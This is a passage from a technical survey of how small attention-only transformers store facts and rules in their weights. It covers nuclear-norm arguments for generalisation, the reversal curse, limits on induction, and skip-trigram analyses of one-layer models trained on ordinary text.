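All three tables give every training prompt a margin of at least 1. The Frobenius norm is smallest for the empty block, and the nuclear norm is smallest for the block at strength 0.577. The test subjects' columns must separate the cities in any case, and a language row that partly repeats the city row lowers the nuclear norm of the whole table. Such repetition does not lower the Frobenius norm, which depends only on the sum of the squared entries.

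The same calculation explains why the strength never exceeds 1. With three training subjects and one test subject per pair, filling the block keeps reducing the nuclear norm until g = 1, where the two rows are identical. A higher g would make them differ again.

### A symmetry argument for learned attention

The calculation so far holds the attention fixed, but the models in the experiment learned their attention weights. Huang and colleagues prove a separate result for the merged model that covers learned attention. If all table entries start out equal and all attention weights start out equal, the test loss stays at or above the logarithm of the number of implications throughout training. For 20 languages this bound is about 3.0, which the experiment's merged model could not get below.

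The gradient shows why. Carla, the test subject from Paris in the earlier example, appears in the training data only in the prompt "Carla lives in". Under gradient descent with very small steps, the entry that links her to a language c changes at the rate

−(attention to Carla) × (share of this prompt in the data) × (probability the model gives c in this prompt)

There is no term for "Carla speaks", because that prompt never occurs in training. Every language is a wrong answer to the question of where Carla lives, and French enters the formula in the same way as the other 19 languages.

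Suppose all languages start with the same entry in Carla's column. The relation columns and the end marker's column also have the same effect on all languages, because every pair has the same number of subjects and swapping the labels of two pairs doesn't change the training problem. All languages therefore get the same probability in this prompt, and their entries in Carla's column change at the same rate and stay equal. Learned attention can speed up or slow down this change, but only equally for every language. On "Carla speaks", the correct language therefore gets a probability of at most 1/20, and the loss is at least log 20.

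In practice, training starts from random weights, so the tie is not exact. But a language that starts with a larger entry in Carla's column gets a higher probability in "Carla lives in", and training lowers its entry faster, so the initial differences tend to shrink. Those that remain are unrelated to which language is correct.

The argument fails for separate matrices because the entry for Carla and French is then a dot product of two vectors, and different training prompts change each vector.

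### What the proofs leave open

For the separate-matrix model, the theory assumes fixed attention with equal weight on the subject and the relation. Huang and colleagues leave learned attention to future work because the three sets of weights interact in complicated ways. They prove that the merged model fails with learned attention, but have not proved that the separate-matrix model succeeds with it.

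Even with fixed attention, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point. This is enough for the merged matrix, because the problem is convex and has a single solution. For separate matrices, the constraints involve a product, so the problem is not convex and a stationary point need not have the smallest norm. For example, each factor's gradient contains the other factor, so an inner dimension in which both matrices start at zero stays unused even if using it would help. Lyu and Li remark that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent misses the largest margin. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Vardi and colleagues (2022) that continuous-time gradient descent finds the global minimum when there are only two classes, and they conjecture that this extends to more. They have therefore proved that the table with the smallest nuclear norm has a filled block, and observed that the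 trained table does too, but the link between these two results is partly conjecture.

The bound on the test margin also needs a regularity assumption. The nuclear norm can have several minimisers, so a less symmetric table might have the same norm as the one given above. Huang and colleagues assume that any asymmetric solution has at least one column whose entries do not sum to zero, and then show that such a table has a larger norm. This assumption excludes asymmetric tables whose columns all sum to zero, which training could produce. Under gradient descent, the sum of all the answers' output vectors keeps its initial value. A column's sum is the dot product of this fixed vector and the token's value vector, so it can change as the value vector grows. The table's entries grow faster because both of their factors grow, so the column sums shrink to zero relative to the entries.

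The gap is less serious than it looks, because averaging any optimal table over all relabellings gives the symmetric solution. The test margins of any optimal table against wrong languages must therefore average g, which rules out an empty block. Only the guarantee for each individual test prompt depends on the assumption.

The theorem also requires the inner dimension to be at least the rank of the solution. The main comparison meets this condition, with a rank of 39 and an inner dimension of 128. The theorem does not cover the success at an inner dimension of 4, because the solution for that split has rank 20. The theory does not describe the table that such a narrow model learns instead.

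Using AdamW instead of plain gradient descent also matters, because AdamW, like Adam, on which it is based, adapts the step size for each parameter. On a small two-dimensional dataset, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam had not reached the usual maximum-margin solution after two million epochs, although gradient descent was approaching it. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) explains more generally that different descent methods maximise the margin relative to different norms. For sign gradient descent, a close relative of Adam, the norm is the largest absolute value of any parameter. In the merged model, filling a block with entries below that maximum would not change this norm, so the norm argument would no longer predict an empty block.

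The symmetry argument for the empty block holds up better under Adam-type methods than the explanation of the filled block does. These methods also make equal updates to entries that have had equal gradients, so the languages' entries would stay equal if they started equal and every step used the whole training set.

### Related theory

Researchers linked factorised matrices to the nuclear norm before anyone applied the link to attention. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar and colleagues studied squared-error problems that many matrices solve equally well. They conjectured that gradient descent on two factors finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm if the weights start extremely close to zero and the steps are extremely small. According to Soudry and colleagues, a 2018 follow-up found a similar bias for exponential loss that did not depend on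 the starting point, under some assumptions about convergence. Huang and colleagues also calculate what this bias means for prompts missing from training.

Later work questioned whether any norm can account for the behaviour of factorised models. Arora and colleagues found in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) that adding factors strengthens the tendency towards low rank in a way that norms do not seem to capture. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020), Razin and Cohen constructed problems in which training drives every norm towards infinity while the matrix gets closer to low rank. These results concern squared error, where a finite solution normally exists. With cross-entropy loss on separable data, the weights grow without limit anyway and the theorems for that case concern only their direction, so the counterexamples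 do not refute the account given here.

They do suggest a rival explanation, that training favours low rank itself. The two explanations predict different block strengths in the main run. Among the tables compared above, the one with the lowest rank has the block at full strength, with a rank of 20 instead of 39, while the one with the smallest nuclear norm has it at a strength of 0.577. Measuring the strength of the trained block would help decide between the explanations. Huang and colleagues describe the training and test blocks as similar in pattern but don't give a ratio.

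Similar results exist for the query-key matrix. According to Huang and colleagues, *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh and colleagues, 2023) and *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (Sheen and colleagues, 2024) showed that training separate query and key matrices implicitly minimises the nuclear norm of their product. Those papers are mainly about optimisation and do not cover how the model handles unseen combinations.

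*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* connects the singular values of the query-key matrix to test error. Its model has an explicit norm penalty, weight decay, which penalises the squared weights of a matrix that serves as both query and key. The theory predicts the full distribution of singular values after training, including a group at exactly zero. Such a group is typical of a nuclear-norm penalty, which lowers every singular value by the same amount and so reduces the small ones to zero. When the strengths of the target's directions follow a power law, the model learns the strongest directions first. The mathematics is close to that of the output-value table, but the loss is squared error and the data are random vectors, so the results do not apply directly to facts and implications.

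Margin arguments have also helped to explain generalisation on another small reasoning task. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) studied transitive inference, in which a model must work out that A implies C from "A implies B" and "B implies C". They arranged the symbols in separate chains and tested models on longer inferences than those in training. They used margin maximisation to explain how the results varied with the number of chains, their length and the width of the model. They also ran experiments on large language models, but caution that their analysis of the small task does not faithfully describe how those models work.

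## Experiments on other small tasks and what their weights show

The separate-matrix model could give a test subject's language because cities and languages come in linked pairs. Researchers have also inspected the weights of small attention models trained on different tasks. Some learn a rule that works on new inputs. Others learn a lookup table, in which each correct answer depends on an entry that must be set during training. To tell them apart, we have to look at how a model handles combinations that were not in its training data, and at which weights training could have changed.

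### Facts without a pattern

The birth years of famous people follow no rule, so a model can only store them one by one. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how many such facts a weight matrix can hold. They give each input token x a random embedding e of length 1 and each answer y a random output vector u of length 1. To store the fact that x has the answer f(x), they add the outer product of the two vectors, which is the matrix of all products between a coordinate of one and a coordinate of the other. The full matrix is the sum over all facts:

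W = Σ u_f(x) e_xᵀ

To look up x, the model multiplies W by e_x and compares the result with every output vector. The score of an answer y is then

score(y) = Σ (u_y · u_f(x′)) × (e_x′ · e_x), summed over all stored tokens x′

The fact about x itself adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and the other facts add noise. In d dimensions, two random unit vectors have a dot product of around 1/√d, so each unrelated fact contributes around 1/d, with a random sign. With N facts the noise is around √N/d, which stays small until N gets close to d². The theorem gives this limit up to logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues also trained such memories, and the largest number of facts these memories could store with 99% accuracy grew as the theorem predicts.

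One-hot embeddings avoid the noise but allow only d tokens, so the matrix stores at most d facts. The extra capacity comes from superposition, which means storing more items than there are dimensions, so that they overlap. A small inner dimension m lowers the limit to about m × d. For a head of width 64 in a model of width 768, that is about 49,000 facts before the logarithmic factors. These figures assume that every input has a different answer. If many inputs share answers, the capacity can be as low as d.

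Most facts need a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital". Nichani and colleagues show that one attention layer can store these facts by adding columns, much as in the example of Ana and Ben. The column for "France" raises the score of every answer about France, the column for "capital" raises the score of every capital, and only Paris gets both. This works only if each relation has its own set of answers. The number of weights must grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts, and a lower bound shows that no other design can do much better. If a fact is missing from the training data, the other columns can't supply it, because the facts are random.

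The facts might be stored in a feedforward layer instead of the output-value table. In this second design, the attention layer passes on the subject and the relation unchanged, so the output-value table is close to an identity matrix, and the feedforward layer after it looks up the answer. In training runs, more feedforward weights could compensate for fewer attention weights, as long as the heads were large enough to pick out the relevant tokens.

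Nichani and colleagues also followed the training of a merged-matrix model with linear attention. If there are many more subjects than relations, each relation occurs in far more facts than each subject does, so the relation columns grow first. For a while the model answers a question about the capital of France with a random capital. In a run with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the loss levelled off at log 8, about 2.08, before falling to zero. The proof requires at least 128 subjects for a task of this size, so the effect seems broader than the theorem. The merged-matrix model of Huang and colleagues never gets past this stage for its test subjects, since it can determine that the answer is a language but not which one.

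The more recent *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the view that facts are stored in a matrix between fixed embeddings. It proves that if the embeddings are trained too, they can hold the relational structure themselves. For random one-to-one mappings from subjects to a shared set of attributes, the embedding dimension then only has to grow with the logarithm of the problem's size.

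### Associations between similar tokens

A matrix built from outer products can also store a more regular structure than a list of facts. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) gives every token a hidden code of m binary features. The model receives tokens whose codes resemble that of a missing token and has to predict the missing one. In the paper's construction, attention is uniform and the value matrix links each token to all tokens whose codes differ from its own in one feature. A token's score is therefore the share of context tokens linked to it.

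With three features, the context 001, 010, 100 gives the token 000 a score of 1, because all three differ from it in one place. The token 011 scores only 2/3, because 100 differs from it in every place. The model can handle contexts it has never seen if they contain enough evidence. A context of 001 alone does not, because three tokens would tie.

Trained models ended up close to this construction. When Jiang and colleagues replaced a trained value matrix with the constructed one, accuracy did not fall significantly, but when they fixed it as the identity, accuracy was clearly lower for short contexts. Models with fewer dimensions than tokens also needed trained embeddings to do well, and the similarity between two of these embeddings fell roughly linearly with the number of features in which the tokens differed. The table thus reflects a real regularity in the data. But every token served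 as an answer during training, so the experiments don't show whether the model could predict a token it had only seen as context.

### Facts learned in one direction

A language model that has learned "Mia manages Leo" often can't complete "Leo reports to". *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces this failure, known as the reversal curse, to individual weights. The paper's one-layer model reads a person and a relation and predicts the other person. The relation token attends only to the person, so the prediction depends only on that person's column of weights.

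The training data contain some pairs in both directions and others in only one. Training on "Mia manages Leo" raises the Leo entry in Mia's column. The Mia entry in Leo's column can change only when Leo is the input, which never happens in training. Zhu and colleagues prove that Leo's whole column stays at zero, so when given Leo, the model does no better than guessing from the entire vocabulary. The pairs it saw in both directions don't help, because they change only their own columns. Zhu and colleagues similarly prove that a model that has learned the steps from A to B and from B to C separately does not learn to go directly from A to C.

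The reversal curse also occurs without the merged matrix used in this analysis, although merging did change the outcome for facts and implications. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model with separate matrices and finds that training in one direction still leaves every possible manager of Leo with the same score. Separate matrices would help only if training connected Leo's value vector to something, but Leo never appears as an input during training.

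They then added sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Leo is Leo". These make Leo an input, and the preference for a small nuclear norm does the rest. We can see this in a stripped-down table without relations, where g is the entry that the reverse question needs:

| | Input: Mia | Input: Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: Mia | 1 | g |
| Answer: Leo | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal entries come from the identity sentences, and the 1 at the bottom left comes from "Mia manages Leo". The nuclear norm falls from about 2.24 when g is 0 to 2 when g is 1, where the columns are identical. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal would be zero and the nuclear norm would be 1 + g for any positive g, so g would stay at 0. The squared Frobenius norm rises with g in both cases, so a merged-matrix model should fail even with the identity sentences.

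Ma and colleagues prove that this is the facts-and-implications task in another form. "The person Mia manages" and "Leo" are two subjects with the same fact, the name Leo. The training data includes the implication, that the manager is Mia, only for the first subject, and the model is tested on it for the second. But the proof assumes that the vector for "reports to" is exactly the negative of the vector for "manages". "Reports to" never occurs in the small model's training data, so its meaning comes entirely from this assumption. A language model would have to learn this relationship in pretraining. A pretrained model with a billion parameters answered 50% of reversed questions when the researchers fine-tuned it on identity sentences, compared with almost none without those sentences.

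Zhu and colleagues also checked whether their analysis describes deeper networks. They trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs of names in both directions and 60 pairs in only one, then gave it single names and recorded the logits of all the others. The correct partner's logit stood out for both directions of the two-way pairs and for the trained direction of the one-way pairs. For the untrained direction, the correct partner's logits were close to zero, and over ten random seeds the model did no better than chance. These logits are the output of the whole network for a one-token prompt, so they do not locate the asymmetry in any particular head.

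Other training methods can produce the reverse answer without a shared representation of the fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) derives the same one-way storage for ordinary left-to-right training on two-token sequences, but not for models trained to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports that adding masking to next-token training helps with the reverse answer only if it sometimes hides the first entity, so the model must predict it. Even then, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse remain far apart, which suggests that the model stores them separately.

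### Rules for new inputs

In the tasks so far, each token has its own column, and a column that training never updates is useless. A model can avoid this limit if its weights act on numbers in the prompt rather than on token identities. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a one-layer linear attention model that solves regression problems. Each prompt contains examples of inputs x and answers y, where y is a weighted sum of the D coordinates of x. The model must estimate the weights of this sum, which differ from problem to problem.

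Each example occupies one column of the prompt. A final column holds the current estimate of the weights and a marker, the number 1. The rows therefore fall into four groups (input, answer, estimate and marker), and the query-key and output-value matrices each divide into 16 blocks. Many of these blocks can't affect the result. The researchers take the result only from the estimate rows of the final column, so the 12 output-value blocks that write to other rows are immaterial. So are eight query-key blocks, because they multiply the final column's input and answer rows, which contain only zeros. Of the 12 blocks that remain, three carry the computation:

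| Block | Learned form | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key, estimate to input | close to the identity matrix | predicts each example's answer from the current estimate |
| Query-key, marker to answer | −1, on the same scale | subtracts the true answer, leaving the error |
| Output-value, input to estimate | a learned matrix, proportional to A | turns the errors into a correction |

With L examples, X for the matrix of their inputs and y for their answers, the layer computes

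new estimate = estimate − (D/L) × A X (Xᵀ estimate − y)

This is a step of gradient descent on the examples, with A adjusting its size and direction. To make the theory tractable, Takanami and Pehlevan train only A and fix every other block. They justify this with heatmaps from models in which they trained everything. In those models, the two query-key blocks were close to their prescribed values, most of the weight in the output-value matrix was in the block for A, and the other blocks were close to zero. The pattern was clearer in models trained on more tasks and examples.

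An immaterial block gets no training signal, so its values in a heatmap mean nothing. Leo's column in the reversal task gets no signal either, but its emptiness matters because the test question uses it. We therefore have to know whether any prompt can use a blank block before we interpret it.

The regression model stores a rule, since it can estimate weights that never occurred in training, but the rule may be inaccurate. When Takanami and Pehlevan repeatedly fed each estimate back into the prompt and applied the layer again, models trained on too few problems gave estimates that improved at first and then got worse. Even a well-trained model needs enough examples in its prompt. With half as many noise-free examples as weights to estimate, about half of the initial squared error remains, however many steps the model takes.

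A reusable rule can also be stored mainly in the query-key weights. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained an image encoder and a text encoder to match rows of ten pixels with captions such as "3 is on the left of 7". Of 20 object types, 15 appeared in pairs during training and five appeared only on their own. With enough object types in training, the encoders also matched images and captions for pairs drawn from those five, even when each encoder had only one attention layer and no feedforward layers.

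Yamamoto and colleagues split the reduced image encoder's attention scores into parts that depend on the objects, on their positions, or on both. One part grew steadily from left to right, regardless of the objects, so a head tended to attend to the object on the right. Models that failed to generalise lacked this gradient. Removing the term that produces it lowered accuracy at telling left from right to nearly 0.5, the level of guessing. An output-value table for this model would show what each object contributes but not how the model tells left from right.

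### Two heads for two names

After "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Finding the name of the recipient is called indirect object identification. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Rabin Adhikari reduced each prompt to a start marker, two different names, one of those names again and an end marker. The model has to predict the name that occurs only once. There are six names, so the task has 60 possible prompts.

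A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. A model with two heads of width 4, and no feedforward layers, got every prompt right. One head struggles if its attention depends only on position, because its table would have to do two opposite things. Seeing a name would have to lower its score relative to the others for the correct name to beat the repeated one, but raise it for the correct name to beat the four absent names. Two heads can do both, since one could raise the scores of the first two names and the other could lower the score of the repeated one.

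The trained heads divide the work in a similar way. The first head's output points mostly along the sum of the two names. The second head's output points mostly along the correct name minus the incorrect one, but also partly along the sum. If the first head adds 1 to both names, and the second adds 1 to the correct name and subtracts 1 from the other, the totals are 2 for the correct name and 0 for the other. The eigenvalues of the output-value matrices fit this description. The first head's eigenvalues are all positive, so it raises the names it attends to. The second head has a mixture of positive eigenvalues and complex ones with negative real parts.

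The attention maps are harder to interpret. On average, the second head splits its attention equally between the repeated name and the other name, wherever the other name appears. But in a one-layer model, the attention score of a position depends only on the position, its token, and the end marker. The ratio between the attention to the first and second names therefore can't depend on which one is repeated, so the averages must combine prompts with quite different patterns. A head that ranked the six names and attended to the latest occurrence of the higher-ranked one would produce the same averages. In that case, the head would be using a learned ranking of these particular names rather than comparing the names in the prompt.

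The perfect score doesn't show whether the model learned a rule or memorised the prompts, because every training batch contained all 60 prompts and none were left for testing. To test for a rule, a researcher could withhold some pairs of names while still training each name with other partners. Because the template is fixed, the score also doesn't show whether the model could handle names in other positions. The model does rely on position to some extent, since a version without position information reached only about 70% accuracy.

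### A task that needs a second layer

A small one-layer model cannot do some tasks, whatever its weights are. The best-known is induction, which requires finding the previous occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. In the string "baebcabebdea", an example from *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), the current token is the final "a". The previous "a" was followed by "b", so the answer is "b".

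*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer model can solve the task only if the product of its number of heads, its width and its bits of numerical precision grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

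The proof splits the model's work between two people, Alice and Bob. The text is a long row of bits with a symbol before each one, and it ends in a question mark. One of the symbols is also a question mark, and the model has to output the bit after it. Alice knows all the bits, and Bob knows only where the earlier question mark is. In a single attention layer, Alice's bits affect the final position only through a weighted average and a total weight in each head. She could send Bob these few numbers, and he could finish the computation and name the right bit. But Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, so a reliable message must be at least as long as the row of bits. The heads can hold that much only if the model grows with the text.

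The underlying problem is that a bit contributes the same amount whether or not a question mark precedes it. For the same reason, the output-value table has no entries for pairs of tokens. A second layer solves this, because the first layer can attach to each token a record of the token before it. A feedforward layer at the end would not help, because the proof already allows any computation after the attention layer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that, by the same kind of argument, small one-layer models cannot check whether brackets are correctly nested.

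This failure comes from the model's limited size, so a large enough one-layer model can still perform induction on short texts. It differs from the reversal curse, where a one-layer model could represent the missing answer but never learns it in training. The indirect-object model avoids the size limit because its prompts have a fixed length, with only three places for a name.

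## One-layer models trained on ordinary text

In the tasks so far, researchers chose the rules themselves, so they knew what to look for in the weights. For ordinary text, researchers have no list of rules to start from. Elhage and colleagues trained one-layer attention-only models on ordinary text, expanded each head's weights into tables over the whole vocabulary, and searched the tables for large entries.

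### Skip-trigrams

Each head yields an output-value table and a second table, computed from the query-key matrix, that holds an attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. Combining one entry from each table links an earlier token, the current token that attends to it, and a possible next token whose logit changes as a result. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram and write it "A … B C". In one of their examples, the earlier token is "Israel", the current token is "K", and the head raises the logit of "nes", which continues the name of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset.

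The path that bypasses the attention layer adds a table of bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. It often covers pairs that general grammatical patterns would not predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A few heads attend mainly by position, for example to the previous token. On this account, the rest of the model is a collection of skip-trigrams.

Each head has two tables of 2.5 billion entries, so the 12 heads have 60 billion entries in total. Each head's four matrices contain only about 200,000 weights, and all heads share the embeddings. Attention scores for different current tokens are hard to compare because the softmax normalizes each current token's scores separately.

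Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. Every entry has a plain meaning and no hidden algorithm remains to be found, but there are far too many entries for anyone to keep in mind at once.

Sometimes the large entries form a simple pattern. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) examined skip-trigrams ending in a quotation mark in a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights were for a verb such as "say" or "whisper" followed by a comma or a colon. This pattern is a good summary of how the head helps to open quotations, but it doesn't cover whatever else the head does.

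### Copying heads

Most heads in Elhage and colleagues' models use much of their capacity for copying. When such a head attends to a token, its output-value table raises that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. Its query-key table restricts attention to tokens that could plausibly come next, so the head repeats earlier words only where they fit.

Some copying depends on how the text is split into tokens. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space comes before it, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit for "alph" as the next token.

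The researchers used eigenvalues to count copying heads without reading billions of entries. If v is a list with one number for each token, and multiplying the output-value table by v gives λ times v, then v is an eigenvector of the table and λ is its eigenvalue. When λ is positive, the tokens with positive numbers in v jointly raise their own logits. For example, such an eigenvector might have positive numbers for singular nouns and negative numbers for plural ones. Roughly, singular nouns would then make other singular nouns more likely and plurals less likely, and plurals would do the reverse.

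The calculation takes little compute because a table from a head of width 64 has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. Multiplying the table's factors in a different order gives a 64-by-64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues. In a head with random weights, about as many eigenvalues are positive as negative, and many are complex. In the trained model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. This matched what the researchers saw when they read the entries.

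Positive eigenvalues suggest copying because the sum of all the eigenvalues equals the sum of the table's diagonal, which contains each token's effect on its own logit. If all the eigenvalues are positive, tokens raise their own logits on average. But an individual token may not, as this invented table for two tokens shows.

| | Input: dog | Input: cat |
|---|---|---|
| Output: dog | 4 | 2 |
| Output: cat | −3 | −1 |

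The eigenvalues are 2 and 1, both positive, and they add up to 3, as the diagonal entries do. Yet attending to "cat" lowers the logit of "cat" and raises that of "dog". This can happen when the eigenvectors are not at right angles, and training does not force them to be.

Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not as proof. They also considered counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, but found no fully satisfactory definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy the gender, number or tense of nearby words without copying the words themselves.

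A more recent analysis may explain why copying is so common. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for the weights of attention-only models early in training on natural text. The weights start close to zero. If t is the number of training steps times the learning rate, the output matrix grows in proportion to t, the value matrix to t² and the query-key matrix to t⁴. Since t is small at this stage, the output-value weights take shape while attention is still almost uniform.

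In their model, the output matrix also serves as the unembedding, so its product with the value matrix is the output-value table. Multiplying the two formulas gives, up to a constant and some centring,

effect of A on C = Σ (how often B comes after A in a text) × (how interchangeable B and C are), summed over all tokens B

Here B can come at any distance after A, and two tokens are interchangeable if similar tokens tend to come just before them. Words often recur within a text, so the tokens after A often include A itself. The formula would then raise the logits of A and similar words, which is the copying pattern. The theorem covers only a limited number of training steps, but in experiments the trained weights stayed close to the formulas for longer.

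### Combinations that one head cannot separate

A skip-trigram has three tokens, but each of a head's tables covers only two. The effect on the next token is a product:

effect = attention from B to A × output-value entry from A to C

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the consequence with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". In both phrases, the head attends back to "keep". Suppose the attention weight is 0.5 from "in" and 0.25 from "at", and the output-value entries for "keep" are 4 for "mind" and 2 for "bay". (These numbers are invented.)

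| | Increase for "mind" | Increase for "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | 2 | 1 |
| "keep … at" | 1 | 0.5 |

The head raises the logits for the real phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but also for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The increases for "mind" and "bay" must have the same ratio after "in" as after "at", because the current token affects only how much attention "keep" gets. Here, "mind" gets a bigger increase than "bay" even after "at".

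Other parts of the model can partly correct this. The bigram table could make "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" came earlier. A second head could take over one of the phrases. The researchers call these unwanted combinations "bugs". They report that bugs are very common in the expanded weights, but that accepting them is probably a worthwhile tradeoff for the model. They did not measure how much the bugs add to the loss.

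The same limit appears in a theorem by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*. They prove that one layer of linear attention can exactly represent any sum of pairwise effects if its width equals the number of token types. In their definition, the strength of an effect may depend on both tokens, but its direction depends only on the token that exerts it. "Keep" could therefore have a stronger or weaker effect after different words, but could not favour "mind" after one and "bay" after another. To overcome this limit, they propose a form of attention in which three or more tokens interact at once.

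### Tokens that compete for attention

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris objected that one-layer models are not collections of skip-trigrams. With softmax attention, a head that attends more to one token must attend less to the others, so the effect of an earlier token can depend on which other tokens are in the text. A skip-trigram does not include those other tokens.

Shlegeris's example is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model has to predict the last letter from the first three. No single earlier letter helps, because A, B, C and D each occur once with T and once with F.

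Adding up skip-trigrams doesn't help either, because the two prompts whose answer is T together contain exactly the same letters as the two whose answer is F. This is also why no table could handle Ana's and Ben's shifts.

One layer with two softmax heads can solve the task. The table shows how strongly each head attends to each letter when the current token is Q, and how attending to that letter changes the logits. Shlegeris uses scores of 100,000, but 10 is enough.

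| Letter | Score, head 1 | Effect, head 1 | Score, head 2 | Effect, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | none | 10 | none |
| B | 10 | none | −10 | none |
| C | 0 | raises T | 0 | raises F |
| D | 0 | raises F | 0 | raises T |
| Q | −10 | none | −10 | none |

For ACQ, head 1 attends almost entirely to C and raises T. Head 2 attends almost entirely to A, which has no effect, so the answer is T. For BCQ, head 1 attends to B, which has no effect, and head 2 attends to C and raises F. Replacing C with D reverses the answer in both cases, as the task requires.

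Someone who read only the output-value tables would wrongly conclude that A and B are irrelevant and that the model can't tell T from F. The columns for A and B are blank in both heads, but these letters determine which head affects the answer. If we add the two tables, C raises T and F equally, and so does D.

In the linear-attention model of Huang and colleagues, a subject's blank entries left the languages tied. But with softmax attention, a token with a blank column can still affect the answer by taking attention away from other tokens.

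A pattern with one more token than a skip-trigram could handle the four strings, but Shlegeris argues that for any fixed pattern length, some one-layer model computes something that patterns of that length cannot express.

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, welcomed the example but described it instead as skip-trigrams competing for attention. Olah had known about the competition but had not realised that it could produce this behaviour. Olah compares it to proteins, which bind to some molecules more strongly than to others. One protein can block another by binding more strongly, but a list of binding strengths still correctly describes both. Similarly, the two tables correctly describe a head as long as the reader remembers that high attention scores can block lower ones.

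This reply justifies the tables but not the idea that a model is a sum of skip-trigrams. The two tables together determine what the two heads compute for every string, but they cannot be interpreted one entry at a time.

Training can produce this kind of interaction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), which Olah co-wrote, describes a two-head model trained on artificial skip-trigrams that all begin with the same token but have different endings. The phrases with "keep" have this form, so we can use them to illustrate the algorithm:

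| Text | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | attends to "in", raises "mind" | attends to "keep", no effect | raises "mind" |
| "in" without "keep" | attends to "in", raises "mind" | attends to "in", lowers "mind" | no effect |

The same two heads can link "at" to "bay" without making "keep … in bay" more likely. Two heads together can therefore avoid the unwanted combinations for many phrases at once. These predictions depend on "keep", but the output-value tables don't show its effect, because its column is blank in both tables and the other entries cancel when we add the tables together.

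Trained models divided the skip-trigrams between the two heads instead of giving each head one clear role. Anthropic presents the result as informal and preliminary. The team had earlier failed to figure out how a more complicated version of the model worked. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* speculates that thinking in skip-trigrams had held them back.

### How well skip-trigrams describe trained models

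These examples show what one-layer models can do, but a model trained on ordinary text might rarely do it. Participants in the REMIX research programme tried to find out how well these patterns describe such a model. Shlegeris gave no figures but summarised their results by saying that skip-trigrams and bigrams describe it "somewhat but not excellently".

The most detailed test since then uses GPT-2 small. The model has 12 layers, but its first attention layer works directly on token embeddings, as in a one-layer model. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) broke down each head's output with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They then looked for skip-trigram-like rules that predict when a feature is active. For example, one feature in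 the first layer is active when the current token is "then" and "If" occurs earlier.

About 100 such rules were enough to describe most features well, and the rules worked better in early layers than in later ones. However, the test was fairly easy because it used only the texts that activated a feature most strongly and random texts that did not activate it at all. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to catch rules that apply too widely.

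They also found that in over a quarter of first-layer features, another token could draw attention away from the one that activates the feature. One feature normally responds to "com" at the end of a web address by attending to the earlier "://". If the word "twitter" is also present, it gets a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079) but contributes almost nothing to the feature (−0.007 against 0.119), so the feature is suppressed. As with A and B in the four strings, a token with a nearly blank entry changes the result.

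Such distractors appeared in 5% to 25% of the texts that matched a rule. To check that the effect was causal, the researchers added a distracting word to the start of texts in the first-layer test. The features became less active, and adding more copies of the word reduced their activity further. A list of skip-trigrams can therefore be right for most texts and still miss a reliable way to switch a feature off.

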